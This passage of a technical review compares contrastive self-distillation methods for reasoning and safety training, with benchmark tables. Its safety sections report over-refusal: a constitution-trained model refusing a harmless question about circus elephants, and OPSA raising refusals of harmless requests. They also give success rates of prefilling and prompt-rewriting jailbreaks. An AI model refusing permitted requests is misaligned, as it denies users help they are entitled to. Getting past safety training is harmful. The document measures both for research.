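The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent. The mathematics score is the average over three sets of competition problems, and the logic score is the average over four sets of puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. OPSD and RLSD are earlier self-distillation methods.

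| Training | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 77.0 | 63.1 |
| RLCSD, correct solution only | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| RLCSD, correct and wrong solutions | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| OPSD, correct solution only | 76.2 | 61.9 |
| OPSD, correct and wrong solutions | 77.2 | 62.8 |
| RLSD, correct solution only | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| RLSD, correct and wrong solutions | 77.2 | 66.9 |

Adding the wrong solutions raised RLCSD's scores by 3.6 and 6.7 points. Part of that gain comes from undoing the damage done by training with only a correct solution, since that version did worse than GRPO on both tasks and, on mathematics, worse than the untrained model. The other two methods gained 1.0 to 1.4 points on mathematics and less than 1 on logic. For OPSD, which trains on whole predictions instead of single scores, the contrast follows the general rule exactly, because the training target is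 the output with the correct solution, amplified against the output with a wrong one.

RLCSD beat GRPO by 0.1 to 1.4 points on mathematics and by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic across four models. Three of the four logic sets have only 100 puzzles, each answered once, so a difference of a few points on any one set could be chance, but the average improved on every model. On two tests of multi-step tasks, in a simulated household and an online shop, RLCSD's success rate was less than one percentage point higher than GRPO's. Each training step took 17% longer than with GRPO, and answers stayed the same length.

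Training still required the ordinary reward. When Pan and colleagues used the contrast alone as the advantage, accuracy fell to 75.7% on mathematics and 62.4% on logic.

### Choosing the wrong solutions

Wrong solutions to a problem vary more than correct ones, which tend to follow a few standard routes. Suppose the model's answer contains a sign error. A wrong solution with the same error makes the mistaken tokens more likely, so their contrast is negative, as it should be. If the wrong solution contains an unrelated error, neither it nor the correct solution makes the mistaken tokens more likely, and the contrast can be positive or negative.

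Pan and colleagues examined the worst case. For each wrong answer, a language model picked the least similar of the other wrong solutions as the negative side. Averaged over all the answer's tokens, the contrast had the wrong sign for 51% of the answers, which is about chance. When they used several wrong solutions and averaged the probabilities, the rate fell below 8%.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of averaging because the program drew the solutions at random instead of picking dissimilar ones. The effect on accuracy is a fairer test. With one random wrong solution instead of four, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.8% on mathematics and from 68.2% to 64.4% on logic. Correct answers are much less sensitive to the choice. With one random wrong solution, the average contrast had the right sign for 98.9% of them.

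RLCSD averages the probabilities rather than their logarithms, so one wrong solution that makes the same mistake can be enough to identify it. Suppose a mistaken token has a probability of 10% given the correct solution, 5% given each of three unrelated wrong solutions, and 80% given a fourth that makes the same mistake. The average for the wrong solutions is 23.75%, so the contrast is log(0.1 ÷ 0.2375), or −0.87. Averaging the logarithms would give a contrast of exactly zero, and using one of the unrelated solutions alone would give +0.69.

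The wrong solutions never include the answer the model is scoring. If the model can see that answer, it gives every token a probability close to 1, which hides the differences between tokens. Including the answer lowered accuracy to 76.8% on mathematics and 63.7% on logic.

### Other ways to form the two sides

Three other methods also train on the difference between two scores for each token. *SIPO* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts right and wrong final answers. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (Ruan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts instructions to think briefly with instructions to think at length. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a strong teacher with a weak one.

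| Method | Positive side | Negative side | Also uses a reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCSD | Model shown a correct solution | Same model shown wrong solutions | Yes |
| SIPO | Model shown the correct final answer | Same model shown a wrong final answer | Yes |
| Light and heavy thinking | Teacher told to think briefly | Same teacher told to think at length | No |
| Strong and weak teachers | Model better than the student | Model worse than the student | No |

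#### Right and wrong final answers

SIPO (self-instructing policy optimisation) avoids mismatched errors: when the model answers a mathematics problem wrongly, the negative prompt contains that same wrong result. The prompt leaves out the reasoning, which probably prevents the overconfidence that Pan and colleagues saw when a model was shown its whole answer. When the model answers correctly, the negative prompt contains the most common wrong result in the group.

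SIPO can also learn from problems that the model never solves. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all have the average reward, so their ordinary advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from them. This happened in 20% to 30% of groups early in a training run and in about 10% at the end. In these groups, the contrast still gives each token a score, although there is no reward to correct the score's sign.

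On six sets of mathematics problems, SIPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 40.8% to 59.4%, while GRPO raised it to 57.3%. Yue and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. They leave RLCSD out of their main comparisons, and the two papers' scores can't be compared directly because Qwen3-8B started at 26.3% on the AIME 2024 competition in the SIPO tests and at 74.2% in the RLCSD tests, so SIPO had far more room to improve it.

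#### Light and heavy thinking

Ruan and colleagues deliberately amplify the tendency towards shorter answers that RLCSD is meant to cancel. In their method, a student model answers questions about images, and a teacher scores each token twice, once under an instruction to think briefly and once under an instruction to think at length. The difference between the two scores is the token's advantage.

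With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 57.0%, and answers shrank from about 2,120 tokens to 910. The best competing distillation method reached 55.2% with 2,080 tokens. The signal doesn't reward correct answers, so the higher accuracy may come from removing reasoning that led the small model to wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.8 and 0.5 points on two benchmarks where answers were already short. The competing methods differ in more than the subtraction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the heavy-thinking prompt contributes.

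Ruan and colleagues also describe a self-distillation version, in which a frozen copy of the student acts as the teacher.

#### Strong and weak teachers

A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student, and writing style is one likely reason. Pan and colleagues trained the same small model with two teachers. One averaged 34.9% on three sets of mathematics problems and produced a student that scored 15.7%. The other averaged 32.5% but wrote more like the student, and produced one that scored 20.7%.

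Hou and colleagues use a weak teacher to help choose which of the strong teacher's preferences to pass on to the student. Training raises a token's probability only if the strong teacher gives it more probability than the student does and the weak teacher gives it less. It lowers the probability if the strong teacher gives the token less than the student does and the weak teacher gives it more. In both cases, each teacher's probability must differ from the student's by more than 5 percentage points. Training ignores all other tokens.

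The evaluation pooled 173 competition problems and counted how many a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. A student model with 1.5 billion weights solved 69.4% before training and 77.5% afterwards, four problems more than the best rival method, which solved 75.1%. In a second set of models, the lead was 13 problems. In the first set, training only on the tokens to be made more likely gave 76.9%, so including the tokens to be made less likely added one problem. On a separate test with one attempt per problem, training only on the tokens to be made less likely scored highest, with 26.8%, compared with 23.8% for training on both kinds and 21.0% for training only on the tokens to be made more likely.

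The method also made a small Qwen3 model better at declining to answer questions when the passage did not contain the answer. The model correctly declined 55.7% of the time before training and 71.6% afterwards, compared with 69.9% for the best rival method.

A rival method shows what can happen without the 5-point rule. It builds a target by adding the logit difference between a strong and a weak model to the student's logits, much as DExperts does. Answers had to begin with a tag in angle brackets, but an invalid opening with a round bracket had an average probability of 71.10% under the target, compared with 1.25% under the strong teacher. The trained Llama model learned the invalid opening, and only 3.4% of its answers matched the reference. Ignoring the formatting error raised this to 34.7%, so the errors were not limited to the opening.

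This is the problem of stray tokens with very large quotients, and the 5-point rule works as a plausibility cutoff. Training raises a token only if the student gives it a probability above 5% and the strong teacher gives it one above 10%, which would normally exclude a token with such a low probability under the strong teacher.

### Self-distillation for safety

In safety training, the extra information is usually a set of rules instead of a solution. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads text and images, a safety constitution and used its predictions to train the same model to behave that way without the constitution. On a set of questions with images, judge models chose the trained model's answers over the original's 64.5% of the time for safety but only 25.0% of the time for helpfulness, where 50% would be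 a tie.

The constitution had made the model a teacher that gave short, cautious answers. Asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and condemned them. The trained model opened with a refusal and gave a brief warning about cruelty. Its answers shared very few words with the constitution, so it was not copying the text.

Wen and colleagues explain this with a geometric model in which safety and expressiveness are opposing directions, so a push towards safety also reduces expressiveness. They assume this opposition, so the model describes the failure more than it explains it. They also blame the training objective, the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises text to which the teacher assigns low probability, so the student's answers become narrow if the teacher's are.

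#### Remedies

The table compares several remedies on the same questions. Each figure is a win rate against the original model.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher shown the constitution | 64.5% | 25.0% |
| Teacher shown an ideal answer instead | 44.7% | 14.4% |
| Constitution, with an extra term to preserve variety | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| Constitution, only adjusting the size of reinforcement-learning updates | 66.9% | 21.0% |
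| Constitution, with a retrained teacher | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| The same, with a reward for whole answers | 84.2% | 75.3% |

The extra term preserved most of the helpfulness but eliminated the safety gain. Letting the constitution adjust only the size of the updates, as RLSD does, did not prevent the loss of helpfulness.

Retraining the teacher worked best. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned it with the constitution in its context. On ordinary questions, they trained it to repeat the original model's answers, so that the constitution would no longer change its style. On safety questions, they trained it on stronger models' safe answers. The original model had rewritten these answers, and the researchers sampled them to match that model's usual answer lengths. The stronger models' answers don't fully explain the improvement, because training on the same data without the constitution reached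 only 62.1% for safety and 62.7% for helpfulness.

The result depends on careful retraining. Leaving out the model's own answers lowered its score on a visual mathematics test from 72.7% to 64.6%. Retraining the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two lowered the student's safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%.

#### Different instructions for different requests

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, try to prevent over-refusal by giving the teacher one instruction for harmful requests, which encourages refusal, and another for harmless requests, which encourages help. Their method, OPSA, uses only one of the two instructions for each request, so it does not subtract one output from the other.

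The refusal instruction was chosen from 30 candidates by its "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which it changes an unsafe answer into a safe one. Three models were trained with three instructions each, and in every model a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. The table gives averages over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. ThinkSafe fine-tunes a model on safe answers that the model wrote earlier under a similar instruction.

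| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

OPSA kept almost all of the models' reasoning ability, but their refusal rate on harmless requests rose tenfold. On Qwen3-1.7B it reached 11.9%, more than twice ThinkSafe's rate.

The protection was strongest at the start of an answer. In the smallest model, the difference between teacher and student peaked within the first ten tokens and was especially large on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Prefilling attacks, which supply such an opening, succeeded at most 3.6% of the time after OPSA training. An attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt based on the model's answers still succeeded 13% to 34% of the time, and it succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe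 on three of the five models.

#### A two-sided contrast for safety

RLCSD suggests another remedy, which is to score each token with a teacher that sees the safety rules and a second teacher that sees a matched text without them, then subtract the second score from the first. The training objectives of Wen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues don't include a second teacher. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a student to match a teacher that sees a written policy, and *StepSafe* (2026) gives the teacher different information for steps to stop and steps to allow. Both compare the teacher with a student that doesn't see the added information, so their results don't show whether subtracting a second teacher's scores would prevent the drift towards caution.

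The drift also occurs outside Wen and colleagues' model. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that refusal guidelines change a teacher's style so much that irrelevant tokens dilute the safety signal. It therefore applies the training selectively.

*SafeSteer* comes closest to a contrast, but uses it only to choose which tokens to train on. Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that refuses everything by adding a refusal direction to a model's hidden states. They compared the teacher's predictions with the original model's to find the 50 tokens that the direction most consistently made more likely, then trained the student to match the teacher on those tokens alone. With 100 harmful requests, this lowered the average success rate of harmful prompts against Qwen2.5-7B from 4.6% to 1.5% and left general ability almost unchanged. On Llama-3-8B, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. None of the twelve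 benchmarks measures over-refusal, which is an important omission because the teacher also refuses harmless requests.

A suitable negative side is harder to find for safety than for mathematics. A neutral text of the same length and format as the constitution would cancel the effect of having a long instruction, as ROSE's nonsense prompt did. But it would not cancel the brevity that the rules themselves cause, since refusals are usually shorter than full answers. Using instructions to be brief and cautious as the negative side could cancel that brevity, but might also remove refusals that the model should give.

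Work on images suggests that a two-sided version would also need to select its tokens. In *Tiny Evidence Region Localization with Selective Contrastive On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Pang, Xu and Teng, 2026), the positive teacher receives an enlarged crop of the important part of an image, and the negative teacher receives the image with that part blurred. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

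| Training | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Towards the positive teacher only | 60.8% | 66.6% |
| Also away from the negative teacher, at every token | 59.3% | 69.1% |
| Also away from the negative teacher, at selected tokens | 64.1% | 72.2% |

Pushing away from the negative teacher at every token helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one. The selective version pushes away only at tokens where the two teachers clearly disagree and the student isn't already much closer to the positive one. Pang and colleagues tuned the thresholds for this selection on three of the benchmarks they used for evaluation, so the gains on new images could be smaller.
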